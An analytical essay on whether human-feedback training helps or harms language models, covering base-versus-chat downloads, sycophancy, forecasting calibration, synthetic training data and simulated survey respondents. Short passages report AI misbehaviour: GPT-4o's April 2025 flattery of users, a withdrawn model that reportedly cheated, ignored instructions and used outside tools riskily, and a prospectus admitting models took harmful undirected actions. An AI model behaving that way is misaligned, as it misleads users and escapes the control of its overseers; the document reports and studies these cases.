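Published weights are the one part of the market where buyers can still easily get both versions. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, list the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size categories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They don't compare base models with chat models themselves, but both versions of six models made the lists:

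| Model | Downloads of base version | Downloads of chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 21.1 million | 42.9 million |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.4 million | 68.6 million |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.3 million | 42.0 million |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.4 million | 6.1 million |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.8 million | 6.1 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20.6 million | 3.9 million |

Base models do surprisingly well in this table, partly because it leaves out every model whose base version was too unpopular for the top ten. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had 152.4 million downloads, while its base version missed the top ten, where the tenth model had 30.2 million. The chat version was therefore downloaded at least five times as often.

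Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Any request for a model's files counts, including those from automated tests and bots. A company that stores its own copy, however, may count only once no matter how much it uses the model. The figure for Llama 3.1 405B is especially doubtful. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 810 gigabytes, and few people have the hardware to run it, so it seems unlikely that 20 million downloads came from people who preferred its base version for writing prompts.

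Many people who download a base model want to train it further. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21% of Hugging Face downloads were of models made from another model by supervised fine-tuning, and 16% were of models made by continued pretraining. Developers can keep building on a model after it becomes less popular to use as it is. In Lambert and Brand's data, Meta's Llama models had dropped out of the ten most used open models on OpenRouter by August 2025, but they were still the starting point for 11% of new derivatives in February 2026.

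People who download a base model may be planning to turn it into a chat model, so the downloads are consistent with the claim that nearly everyone uses chat models. They do show that base weights are useful for building other models, and revenue from chat products doesn't measure that use.

### Buying a bundle

The $20-a-month ChatGPT plan includes much more than a model trained on human feedback. According to Mediasat, it now comes with "dots", agents that run all the time, watch the user's email and calendar, and browse websites on their own computer. In the United States, they can also pay for purchases once the user confirms. Anthropic's larger customers increasingly buy applications too. In the third quarter of 2026, more than half of those paying it at least $100,000 a year used both its developer platform and at least one of its apps, up from about 30% at the end of 2025.

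The models inside these products have also had reasoning training and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Suppose a base model is worth $100 a month to a customer, reasoning and tools add $80, and human feedback takes away $10. The customer would still choose the bundle, worth $170, over the base model, so sales figures can't rule out that human feedback made the bundle worse.

The example is somewhat artificial because the parts of the bundle depend on each other. An agent that reads email is useless if it can't follow instructions. Human feedback helped teach models to do this, but supervised fine-tuning also teaches it. The 73% preference for InstructGPT over the version trained only on demonstrations is therefore better evidence for human feedback than revenue is. But that result is four years old, and developers' other training methods have improved a lot since then.

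Human feedback rewards several things at once. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that if raters rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harmlessness, the model would probably be more capable, so the harmlessness part still carries an alignment tax. The authors reply that the difference between GPT-4 and its base model goes far beyond refusals. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because rewards for helpfulness could account for the whole gain while rewards for harmlessness reduced it slightly.

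The InstructGPT results can't settle this, because OpenAI put helpfulness first in training and let the model comply with harmful requests. When the researchers asked both models for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

### Useful but not necessarily aligned

InstructGPT shows that a model can be popular without being aligned. It followed instructions better than GPT-3, which made it more useful but also more harmful when users asked for toxic output.

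Anthropic's prospectus reports that revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier. Customers evidently found the company's models worth buying despite their flaws. In the first of the prospectus's 88 risk factors, Anthropic admits that its models have behaved "in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", including by taking harmful actions that nobody had directed.

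The market does reward some parts of alignment, because an agent that ignores its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which according to TVN24 strayed too often from its instructions, tended to cheat and sometimes used outside tools even when this was risky. The next day OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which was nearly as advanced, cost a fifth as much and responded better to instructions. OpenAI presumably had safety reasons for its decision, but a business would also have good reason to prefer Sol.

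Customers' purchases are therefore decent evidence that a model does what they ask, but poor evidence about whether it is honest when nobody checks or safe for third parties.

### When people reward flattery

The argument from what people buy also holds only if buyers choose what is better for them. People often like being agreed with, so a model trained on their reactions can learn to flatter. In the reward-tilting formula, a small bonus for agreement makes every agreeable answer more likely, whether or not it is true. The flattery would then raise the model's ratings, and anyone relying on the argument would mistake a fault for an improvement.

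This happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it praise users' ideas and endorse their decisions with little regard for merit. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later, after widespread complaints and ridicule. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it in a trial before release seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead.

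A thumbs-up records how someone felt about an answer when they read it, not whether the advice turned out well. The April update is a clear case of users' ratings favouring a worse model. Its ratings looked good, but many of the people who then used it for a few days thought it was bad.

The second episode is harder to interpret. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) relays a report that ChatGPT's growth slowed that autumn after the backlash, while competition was also increasing.

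Users probably protested partly because GPT-5 flattered them less, since many complained that it was cold. A developer that reduces flattery may therefore lose customers. But users also complained about shorter answers and about losing, without warning, a tool they had built their routines around. Warmth also isn't the same as flattery, because a model can be friendly while telling someone that their business plan won't work.

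The protesters may also have been few. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in early 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Only paying customers could choose it, so the share among them was higher, but probably still a small minority.

Some evidence suggests that the market can correct flattery. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, and by August 2026 it was advertising the opposite quality. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* describes a model that offers corrections where simple agreement would mislead. But users caught the April update because its flattery was crude. They would be much less likely to notice a model that agreed with them slightly too often, and might just think it was good.

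Flattery can't explain away the 2022 results, because it wouldn't halve a model's rate of made-up facts, and GPT-3's habit of continuing a request instead of answering it was a real defect. Flattery is a bigger problem when comparing today's chat models, which all follow instructions reasonably well. When two answers are both competent, small differences in tone can decide which one people prefer. Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two unnamed models, now adjusts its standard scores for style.

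### The average user and the rest

A chat model is almost certainly better than its base model for someone who wants a question answered or a task done. The InstructGPT comparisons support this without relying on sales, and the gap was too large for a modest bias among the labellers to reverse.

Labellers preferred InstructGPT to a well-prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, but that average is compatible with very different markets. If every customer would have preferred InstructGPT for about 71% of their requests, hardly anyone would have wanted the base model as their main tool. If 71% of customers would always have preferred InstructGPT and the other 29% would always have preferred GPT-3, there would have been a large market for base models. The truth was presumably much closer to the first case, since even labellers judging the same pair of answers agreed only about 73% of the time, and much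 of the 29% could be ordinary disagreement.

Sales in 2026 can't settle the question either. A forecaster who needs well-calibrated probabilities might prefer a base model as strong as the best chat models, but no leading closed developer sells one, so sales can't reflect that preference.

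## Forecasting

A forecaster's product is a probability, so poor calibration damages the very thing the customer pays for. If an event's true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term is uncertainty that no forecaster could remove, and the second is the penalty for miscalibration. For events that happen 70% of the time, forecasts of 70% score 0.21 on average. Forecasts of 96%, roughly the average confidence of Gemma-3-27B's chat version on exam questions, would score 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

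Many chat models seem to be underconfident about the future, giving forecasts that are too close to 50%. A chat model that was as overconfident about the future as it is about exams would be useless as a forecaster.

### The base-model conjecture

Metaculus, a site where people forecast real events, ran a tournament in 2024 that compared bots built on language models with professional forecasters. The professionals sometimes gave probabilities below 2% or above 90%, while the bots stayed closer to 50%. A commenter on the results suspected that post-training was the cause, since the bots presumably all used chat models, and suggested that a base model such as Llama 3.1 405B ought to be better calibrated. Metaculus did not yet know of any entrant who had used one.

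The conjecture is reasonable, because base models are well calibrated on many exam questions, but the bots' caution doesn't establish it. Hedging means giving forecasts closer to 50% than the evidence warrants, and a bot that has found less evidence than a professional should be closer to 50%. To show that the bots were hedging, we would need to find, for example, that events they gave a 60% chance happened 75% of the time.

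Base models also have disadvantages as forecasters. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when reasoning step by step, and a good forecast usually needs some reasoning. The best current systems also search the news, which requires a model that follows instructions and uses tools.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, made a small direct comparison. They gave yes/no questions from Metaculus to two base models from the OLMo family and to their instruction-tuned versions:

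| Model | Questions | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Brier-type score, base | Brier-type score, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 188 | 21% | 65% | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 145 | 51% | 59% | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The tuned versions did better on both measures, contrary to the conjecture. But an accuracy of 21% on yes/no questions is far below the 50% expected from random guessing. A model with that score is probably giving one answer too often or failing to answer in the requested form, which has little to do with its ability to forecast. The tuned models also got an extra line of instructions.

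The gap for OLMo-2 is only 0.03. In the same study, combining ten outputs from Llama-7B in a different way lowered that model's score from 0.52 to 0.29 with almost no change in accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues also used an unusual score, which compares each model's confidence with a target derived from the Metaculus crowd's final forecast, not with the outcome. Their formula can't produce a target above 0.73, even if the crowd was certain and right. The worst possible score on any question where the crowd favored the correct answer is therefore about 0.53. For OLMo-7B to average 0.82, the crowd would need to have favored the wrong answer on at least three-fifths of the questions just before they resolved. That is hard to believe, so the published scores may not follow the published formula.

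Every score in the table is worse than that of a constant 50% forecast, whichever scoring formula was used. The researchers warn that the gains from tuning may not be statistically robust. The comparison is slight evidence against the conjecture for small, old models, but poor evidence about a base model as strong as today's best chat models.

### Overconfident about exams, hesitant about the future

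Most of the exam results concern the probability a model assigns to an answer. A forecast is a probability stated in text, so raters can reward it like any other text.

Suppose that a base model, asked about an election, would write "60%", "75%" or "90%" with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, for an average forecast of 75%. If raters prefer cautious predictions, training might change those probabilities to 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The model would then write "60%" nearly every time, just as it picks the same exam answer nearly every time, and its average forecast would fall to 62%. Narrowing can therefore make a model's output probabilities overconfident while making its written forecasts too cautious.

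Raters might well prefer cautious forecasts, because they can't look up the answer. A forecast of 60% seems sensible whatever happens, while one of 95% can look reckless, even though a firm answer to an exam question sounds knowledgeable. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't fit easily with Leng and colleagues' finding that reward models often favour confident-sounding answers. For both to be true, the preference for caution would have to be specific to predictions.

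### Bridgewater's forecaster

The investment firm Bridgewater built one of the best-documented forecasting systems, described in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025). Ten copies of a chat model, by default OpenAI's o3, search the news independently and each give a probability. A supervisor model looks for disagreements among the copies and runs further searches to settle them. A formula then pushes the combined forecast away from 50%.

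The team included the formula because it found that language models hedge, for example by giving a 60% probability to events that deserved 85%. It said RLHF was the "likely" cause but did not test that explanation. Changing the prompt did little to reduce the hedging.

The report's two examples of hedging are less striking. In one, o3 put the chance that César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later at 98%, then lowered it to 97% to allow for unknown risks. The record stood, so the change worsened its Brier score by 0.0005. In the other, o3 gave a 60% chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month, after finding that it had risen in roughly 61% of months. The index rose, but a single rise can't show that 60% was too low.

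The correction, called Platt scaling, multiplies the log odds of a forecast by a factor a:

$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

A factor above 1 makes forecasts more extreme, the opposite of the temperature adjustment that makes overconfident exam answers less extreme. Bridgewater used √3, or about 1.73. A forecast of 0.70 has odds of 2.33 to 1, which have a natural log of 0.847. Multiplying the log by √3 gives 1.468, which corresponds to odds of 4.34 to 1 and a probability of 0.81. The same formula changes 0.55 to 0.59 and 0.90 to 0.98, and leaves 0.50 unchanged.

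Moving the forecast from 0.70 to 0.81 improves the expected Brier score only if the events happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts. If they happen 80% of the time, the score improves from 0.170 to 0.160. If they happen 70% of the time, as originally forecast, it worsens from 0.210 to 0.223.

On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a widely used test of AI forecasters, the correction improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Some of that gain may come from the supervisor, because Alur and colleagues report the same score for the whole system. When they learned the correction from a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, so just over half of the gain remained.

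### Is human feedback the cause?

People also hedge in this sense, though they have had no RLHF. Alur and colleagues applied the same correction to the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. A factor of 1.72 improved these forecasts most, almost exactly the factor that Bridgewater used for its models.

This is probably because combined forecasts tend to be too cautious even if each forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose two people start from 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen both pieces should give about 84%. The superforecasters' median and Bridgewater's combined forecast both pool several judgements. The value of √3 comes from theoretical work on combining forecasts.

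The factor that would have worked best for Bridgewater's system was 2.27, higher than for the superforecasters. The difference may come from hedging by the models or from the different ways the two groups' forecasts were combined. A better test would run the same system with checkpoints of one model from before and after preference training. If human feedback causes hedging, the later checkpoint should need a larger factor.

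Chat models don't always hedge their forecasts either. On 64 prediction markets that had closed by late August 2025, Bridgewater's system scored 0.100 with access to news searches and 0.361 without. Forecasts between 40% and 60% can't average worse than 0.36 even if all of them lean the wrong way, so without news the system must often have been confidently wrong. The correction may have contributed, because it also pushes mistaken forecasts away from 50%. But removing news access worsened the score about 40 times as much as the correction improved it on ForecastBench, so a customer should worry about the search tool first.

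### When the same correction made forecasts worse

A year later, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), from Bridgewater and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried the factor of √3 again in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They applied it to forecasts that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made with web search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. The Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They did not test whether a difference this small could be due to chance, but the improvement seen in 2025 clearly did not recur.

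GPT-5.1 may hedge less than o3, although its prompt included a warning that the scoring would penalise overconfidence, which should have encouraged hedging if anything. Or the team may have corrected different things in the two years. In 2025 they corrected a combination of ten forecasts, but the uncorrected score in 2026 comes from a single run, so that year they probably corrected single runs, where there is no averaging to undo.

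Single runs are also very noisy. When the team asked GPT-5.1 about an event and, separately, about its opposite, the two probabilities typically summed to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. Hedging alone does not explain this gap, since a model that hedges could still answer 60% to one question and 40% to the other. Averaging ten runs cut the typical gap to about 11 points and improved the Brier score by 6.6%. The correction widened the gap to about 27 points because it multiplies the log odds, which exaggerates errors along with real information.

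Yuan and colleagues got their best results by training a smaller chat model to read the forecasts and the reasoning for a group of related questions, then revise them together. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%. In their tests, they could not distinguish this gain from the 6.6% gained by plain averaging, although the trained model's answers contradicted one another much less.

The two results suggest that the right factor depends on the model and on how the system combines its forecasts, whereas one factor should work for all chat models if human feedback made them hedge by a similar amount. A buyer would have to estimate the factor from forecasts with known outcomes, and do so again after each change of model.

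### Training on resolved questions

Developers can also train a model on questions that have already been resolved, and reward it for accurate probabilities. If the outcome y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the reward for a forecast p is the Brier score with its sign reversed:

$$R = -(p-y)^2$$

If an event has a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 70% receives an average reward of −0.21, compared with −0.30 for a forecast of 100% and −0.25 for one of 50%. Both overconfidence and hedging therefore reduce the reward. A reward for pleasing answers is instead highest for whatever number raters like, and a reward for picking the right side gives 51% and 99% the same credit.

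In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model this way. They used 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and later added 100,000 machine-written questions. Each prompt contained news headlines from before the forecast date. They trained the model on each question only once, in chronological order, because a second pass would have let it learn outcomes it was meant to predict.

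Three of the paper's authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells forecasting technology. The company also produced *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), which trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Like the Brier score, this reward favours honest probabilities, but it penalises confident mistakes more severely. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Georgia Tech and Amazon, used the Brier score and trained its model to search for evidence as well as to forecast.

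| Study | Starting model | Test questions | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 to 0.190 | 0.089 to 0.062 |
| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 to 0.179 | 0.218 to 0.104 |
| Ye and colleagues (2026) | GLM-4.5-Air | 230 events from Forecast-Dojo | 0.731 to 0.626 | – |

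The last row is on a different scale because many of its questions have several options and the score adds up the errors on all of them. Giving every option equal probability scores 0.771. The papers call their starting models "base" or "pretrained", but all three had already been through post-training.

In the first row, the trained model's score combines seven runs, so the comparison slightly overstates the benefit of training. A single run of the version trained on 10,000 questions scored 0.199. To check for this effect, the second study combined seven runs of the untrained model, which reached only 0.239.

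The gains also go beyond better calibration. Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's losses into an information gap, from failing to find the relevant evidence, and a reporting gap, from giving the wrong probability for the evidence found. Their training reduced both. Their model also picked the right outcome 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6% before training.

### How a training detail can create overconfidence

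Outcome training can also produce miscalibration even without human raters. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, generates several answers to each question and compares their rewards. Standard GRPO divides the differences by their standard deviation so that every question has a similar influence.

Dividing by the standard deviation is a mistake when the model is forecasting probabilities. Suppose an event has a true probability of 90% and the model's forecasts vary slightly around 90%. If the event happens, a small increase in the forecast raises the reward at a rate of 0.2. If it doesn't, the same increase lowers the reward at a rate of 1.8. The first case is nine times as common but changes the reward one-ninth as much, so the two cancel and the forecast stays at 90%. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the two cases equal weight. Training then pushes the forecast up nine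 times out of ten, and it drifts towards 100%.

Turtel and colleagues saw something like this in their 2025 experiments. With the standard method, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% were that extreme. In one case the model reasoned that an outcome's probability was "almost zero" and then gave a forecast of zero. A developer who noticed such overconfidence in a model might wrongly suspect that preference training had caused it.

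### AI forecasters and people in late 2026

The AIA Forecaster was among the first systems to match superforecasters on a large set of questions. Alur and colleagues report these Brier scores:

| Forecaster | 498 ForecastBench questions | 1,610 prediction-market questions |
|---|---|---|
| General public (median) | 0.145 | – |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.122 | 0.132 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.111 | – |
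| AIA Forecaster | 0.108 | 0.126 |
| Market price | – | 0.111 |

The system's small lead over superforecasters could easily be chance. It did worse than busy prediction markets, but an average that gave it a third of the weight and the market price the rest scored 0.106 (lower is better), beating the market price alone. The 14-billion-parameter model from Lightning Rod Labs also did worse than its market, scoring 0.190 to the market's 0.151.

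The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in July 2026 that AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the human baseline, which dates from 2024. The objection has some force because new models answer new questions, so comparing them with people who answered in 2024 requires adjusting for the difficulty of each set. The human sample was also small, with an average of eight superforecasters per question and sometimes only three.

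Giving new systems the 2024 questions avoids the adjustment, but the answers may leak. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes leaks through a model's training data from leaks through the evidence it receives. Bridgewater avoided the first kind by using o3, whose training data ended well before the events it was tested on, but found the second surprisingly hard to prevent. An old article can contain a live share price, and a search engine usually returns the current version of a Wikipedia page. The team estimated that 1.65% of its search results revealed something about the future, and pessimistic assumptions about these leaks barely changed its score. But when it tried another OpenAI model, 17% of the searches leaked, and that model falsely appeared to be the best.

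Metaculus's tournaments avoid leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Its report on the first quarter of 2025 was titled "Pro forecasters crush bots". That result is now old, and Alur and colleagues point out that only 48 of the series' questions allowed a comparison with people. By November 2026, Yuan and colleagues were describing the best systems as competitive with expert forecasters. Rough parity with superforecasters therefore seems likely, but a new head-to-head contest on unresolved questions would be much better evidence.

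### What remains of the original cost

All of these systems use post-trained models. Their success shows that human feedback doesn't prevent a model from becoming a good forecaster, whatever it does to the model's probabilities. Someone who wants forecasts in 2026 can buy a system built on a chat model and doesn't need to wait for a developer to sell a strong base model.

News searches, averaging and better reasoning all improve forecasts, and together they could easily hide a loss from human-feedback training. Bridgewater's system might have scored even better with an equally capable model without preference training, so its score doesn't rule out the possibility that the training made forecasts worse.

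The improvement from outcome training also can't be used to estimate how much preference training worsens forecasts. Turtel and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek's R1. That model had no preference training of its own, although R1 did, and its forecasts still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.089. At least some of the error that outcome training corrects may therefore come from imitating another model's text, or from not having been trained to forecast.

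The repair looks like a modest development cost for a developer that sells forecasts. That model was trained on a single machine with eight graphics processors, and the 2026 study from Lightning Rod Labs needed only about 5,000 questions. But the tests cover only forecasting, so they don't show whether the trained models remain as pleasant to use for everything else.

To measure how much human-feedback training still worsens a model's forecasts, someone would have to take checkpoints of one strong model from before and after that training. They would then give both checkpoints the same outcome training and search tools, and compare their Brier scores on events that haven't happened yet.

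## Synthetic data and simulated respondents

Some uses of a model require many different answers, whereas a forecaster can work with one good one. A developer that uses one model to write training data for another needs examples that cover the whole subject. A researcher who uses a model in place of survey respondents needs answers that vary as much as people's do. If the narrower range of answers caused by post-training does practical harm, the harm should show up in these two uses.

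### Why training data needs variety

Suppose a developer wants 1,000 maths problems in a subject with 100 kinds of problem. A model that writes every kind equally often will produce about ten of each. A narrower model might put 90% of its output into ten kinds and spread the rest over the other 90. Each of these ten then appears about 90 times, and around 30 of the rarer kinds never appear. The developer would need about 9,000 problems from the narrower model to get ten of every rare kind.

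Repeated examples teach the new model little. Once it can solve a kind of problem, another copy barely changes its weights but takes as much computing as a new example. Repetition can also do harm. A model trained to predict text learns how often things occur, so it learns to favour whatever the first model produced most often, and it may memorise the wording of a problem instead of the method. If it then generates data for a third model, the range of examples can shrink further with each generation.

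In its 2025 report on Kimi K2, Moonshot AI compared training on repeated text with training on rephrased text. An early version of the model scored 23.8% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, after ten passes over the original encyclopedia text. It scored 28.9% after one pass over each of ten rephrasings. But ten passes over a single rephrasing gave 27.4%, so the variety of rephrasings accounted for less than a third of the 5.1-point gain.

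### Base drafts and chat revisions

*BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a base model's variety is useful in training data. The team gave the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B three examples from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and had each version write 1,000 more. The base model's problems were more varied, with an average similarity between two problems' embeddings of 0.313, compared with 0.421 for the chat model. This was despite the team sampling the base model at a lower temperature, which makes output less random.

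The chat model's problems were more realistic than the base model's. GPT-4o had to pick out the one synthetic problem in a group of four. It missed the chat model's problems 51% of the time and the base model's 44% of the time. Random guessing would miss 75% of the time.

In BARE, short for Base-Refine, the base model writes the drafts and a chat model revises each one separately, with instructions to correct errors but keep the theme. In one draft, 45 pupils were going on a trip in buses that held 23. In the base model's solution, the school hired one bus and sent the other 22 pupils in its van. The chat model reworded the question to rule out the van and corrected the answer to two buses. Revision left the variety of the drafts almost unchanged and raised GPT-4o's miss rate to 54%.

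The team then fine-tuned a small chat model, Llama 3.2 1B, on problems from each source and tested it on 500 GSM8K problems:

| Source of the 1,000 training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 21.8% |
| Chat model alone | 17.8% |
| Base model alone | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o alone | 22.4% |
| People (GSM8K's own training set) | 26.6% |
| Chat drafts, chat revisions | 25.4% |
| Base drafts, chat revisions (BARE) | 29.8% |
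| Chat drafts, GPT-4o revisions | 30.8% |
| Base drafts, GPT-4o revisions (BARE) | 35.8% |

The small model scored 4.7 points higher when trained on the base model's problems than when trained on the chat model's. However, it scored 21.8% before this training, and the base model's problems barely raised that score, while the chat model's problems lowered it.

The 101% improvement reported in the paper's abstract compares accuracies of 35.8% and 17.8%. The higher figure comes from BARE with GPT-4o as the reviser, and the lower one from data that reduced accuracy. A fairer comparison uses the same reviser for both sets of drafts. Base-model drafts then raise accuracy over the chat model's drafts by 4.4 points with the Llama reviser and 5.0 with GPT-4o. The revision step matters more, because revising the chat model's own drafts raised accuracy by 7.6 points. On 500 problems, a gap of 4 or 5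 points could be chance, although finding it with both revisers makes that less likely.

Results on other tasks were mixed. With the 70B models, BARE's data beat the chat model's on questions about medical abstracts, 79% to 73%. It was slightly behind on questions about Wikipedia articles, 54% to 55%, and on predicting the output of programs, 25.6% to 26.0%. On the programming task, the base model's drafts were less varied than the chat model's because the base model kept copying phrases from the examples. Zhu and colleagues found that BARE did better on the Wikipedia and programming tasks when GPT-4o did the revising.

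BARE's advantage also depends on starting with very few examples. When the team drew the three examples in each prompt from a larger pool, the chat model's data improved, and it caught up with BARE's once the pool held about 100 problems. A developer can easily find 100 school maths problems, but collecting 100 good cases of a rare disease might take months.

### How developers get variety from chat models

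Developers usually get variety by changing the prompt, and one method is to start from existing documents. Zhu and colleagues cite OSS-Instruct, which used 80,000 code snippets to generate programming exercises, and Humpback, which started from over 500,000 pieces of text. A chat model may keep producing the same exercise about sorting a list, but it can't easily do so when the prompt contains a program for booking flights.

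Personas are another common way to add variety. The developers of Tülu 3, for example, had models write prompts from the points of view of many invented people. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a range of personas, the similarity of its maths problems fell from 0.427 to 0.308, about the same as the base model's. But the small model trained on those problems scored 24%, compared with 33% when it was trained on problems from BARE, using an 8-billion-parameter base model and GPT-4o. They explain that the personas mostly changed the story around a problem. For example, a problem about a baker's muffins can require the same sum as one about a pirate's coins.

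Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024) had more success with personas in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, probably because their prompts also varied the subject. They extracted 620,000 topics from Wikipedia and used them to prompt chat models, mainly GPT-4o, to write textbook-style passages. They then trained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of this text and 34 billion tokens of real text. They tested the models on common-sense and reading questions.

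To measure variety, the team showed a language model ten passages at a time and had it sort them into groups. The score is the number of groups divided by the number of passages per group, averaged over 5,000 rounds. Ten unrelated passages score 10, two groups of five score 0.4, and a single group scores 0.1.

Training data with higher scores generally produced better models. Covering more topics helped, but too many passages on each topic made the data redundant and lowered performance. Prompts that varied both the style and the intended reader gave the best results. Using too much synthetic text relative to real text could hurt performance. Variety in the pretraining data had a larger effect after supervised fine-tuning than before it, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model would underestimate the value of that variety.

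These experiments don't completely isolate the effect of variety. GPT-4o's text was more varied than GPT-3.5's and trained better models, but GPT-4o also makes fewer mistakes. The generators Chen and colleagues compare in their summary are all chat models. Their results are good evidence that training data should be varied, but they also suggest that a developer with enough topics can get much of that variety without a base model.

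Developers also rephrase existing text, as Moonshot did, or combine several generators. Alibaba used general, mathematical and programming models from its Qwen2.5 series to write trillions of tokens for Qwen3, including textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and code. Using specialised models for different subjects broadens the data. Giving the same open-ended prompt to several companies' chat models adds less variety than their number implies. Their answers tend to be alike, so a second set of seed documents would probably add more variety than a second chat model.

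### Simulated survey respondents

Market researchers and social scientists sometimes use language models to predict how people would answer a survey. The model's answers then have to reproduce the disagreement among those people. If 70% of people support a policy, a model that answers "support" every time misrepresents public opinion by leaving out the other 30%.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers to multiple-choice questions, including opinion surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. Each prompt describes a group, such as US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the model predicts what share of the group chose each option.

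The score uses total variation distance (TVD), the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If P is the human distribution, Q the model's prediction and U an even split across the options, the score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even split scores 0. Suppose 70% of people answer yes. An even split is off by 20 percentage points. A prediction of 80% is off by 10 and scores 50, while a prediction of 96% is off by 26 and scores −30, so an overconfident model can do worse than one that knows nothing. (In practice, the benchmark divides by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula fails when people split evenly.)

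These are the scores for the 13 base models that the team tested alongside a chat version:

| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.7 | 18.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.5 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
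| OLMo-2-7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |

Base models did better than their chat versions at 8 billion parameters and below, but the chat versions won seven of the eight comparisons above that size, so post-training does not simply destroy the variety needed for simulating respondents. Gemma-3-12B's chat version scored more than twice as high as its base version, although Hu, Minixhofer and Collier found the chat version's confidence on exam questions badly inflated. Anthropic's chat model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 40.8.

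### Describing a crowd and imitating one

The chat models did well partly because of how the researchers asked for their answers. The researchers read the probability that base models assigned to each option's letter, but they asked chat models to write out percentages, such as "Option A: 30%, Option B: 70%". When they used letter probabilities for chat models instead, every chat model they tried did much worse, and many scored far below zero.

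A chat model can therefore describe a spread of opinion that it can't imitate. A researcher who has the model play a thousand respondents, one at a time, is sampling from those narrow letter probabilities and could get a nearly unanimous panel. Asking the model once for percentages is cheaper and more accurate. This helps researchers who want to know how a group's answers split, but it helps less if they need individual respondents who can each answer follow-up questions.

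Using the best method for each kind of model gives buyers a fair comparison, but the gap between base and chat scores then reflects the difference in method as well as the effect of training.

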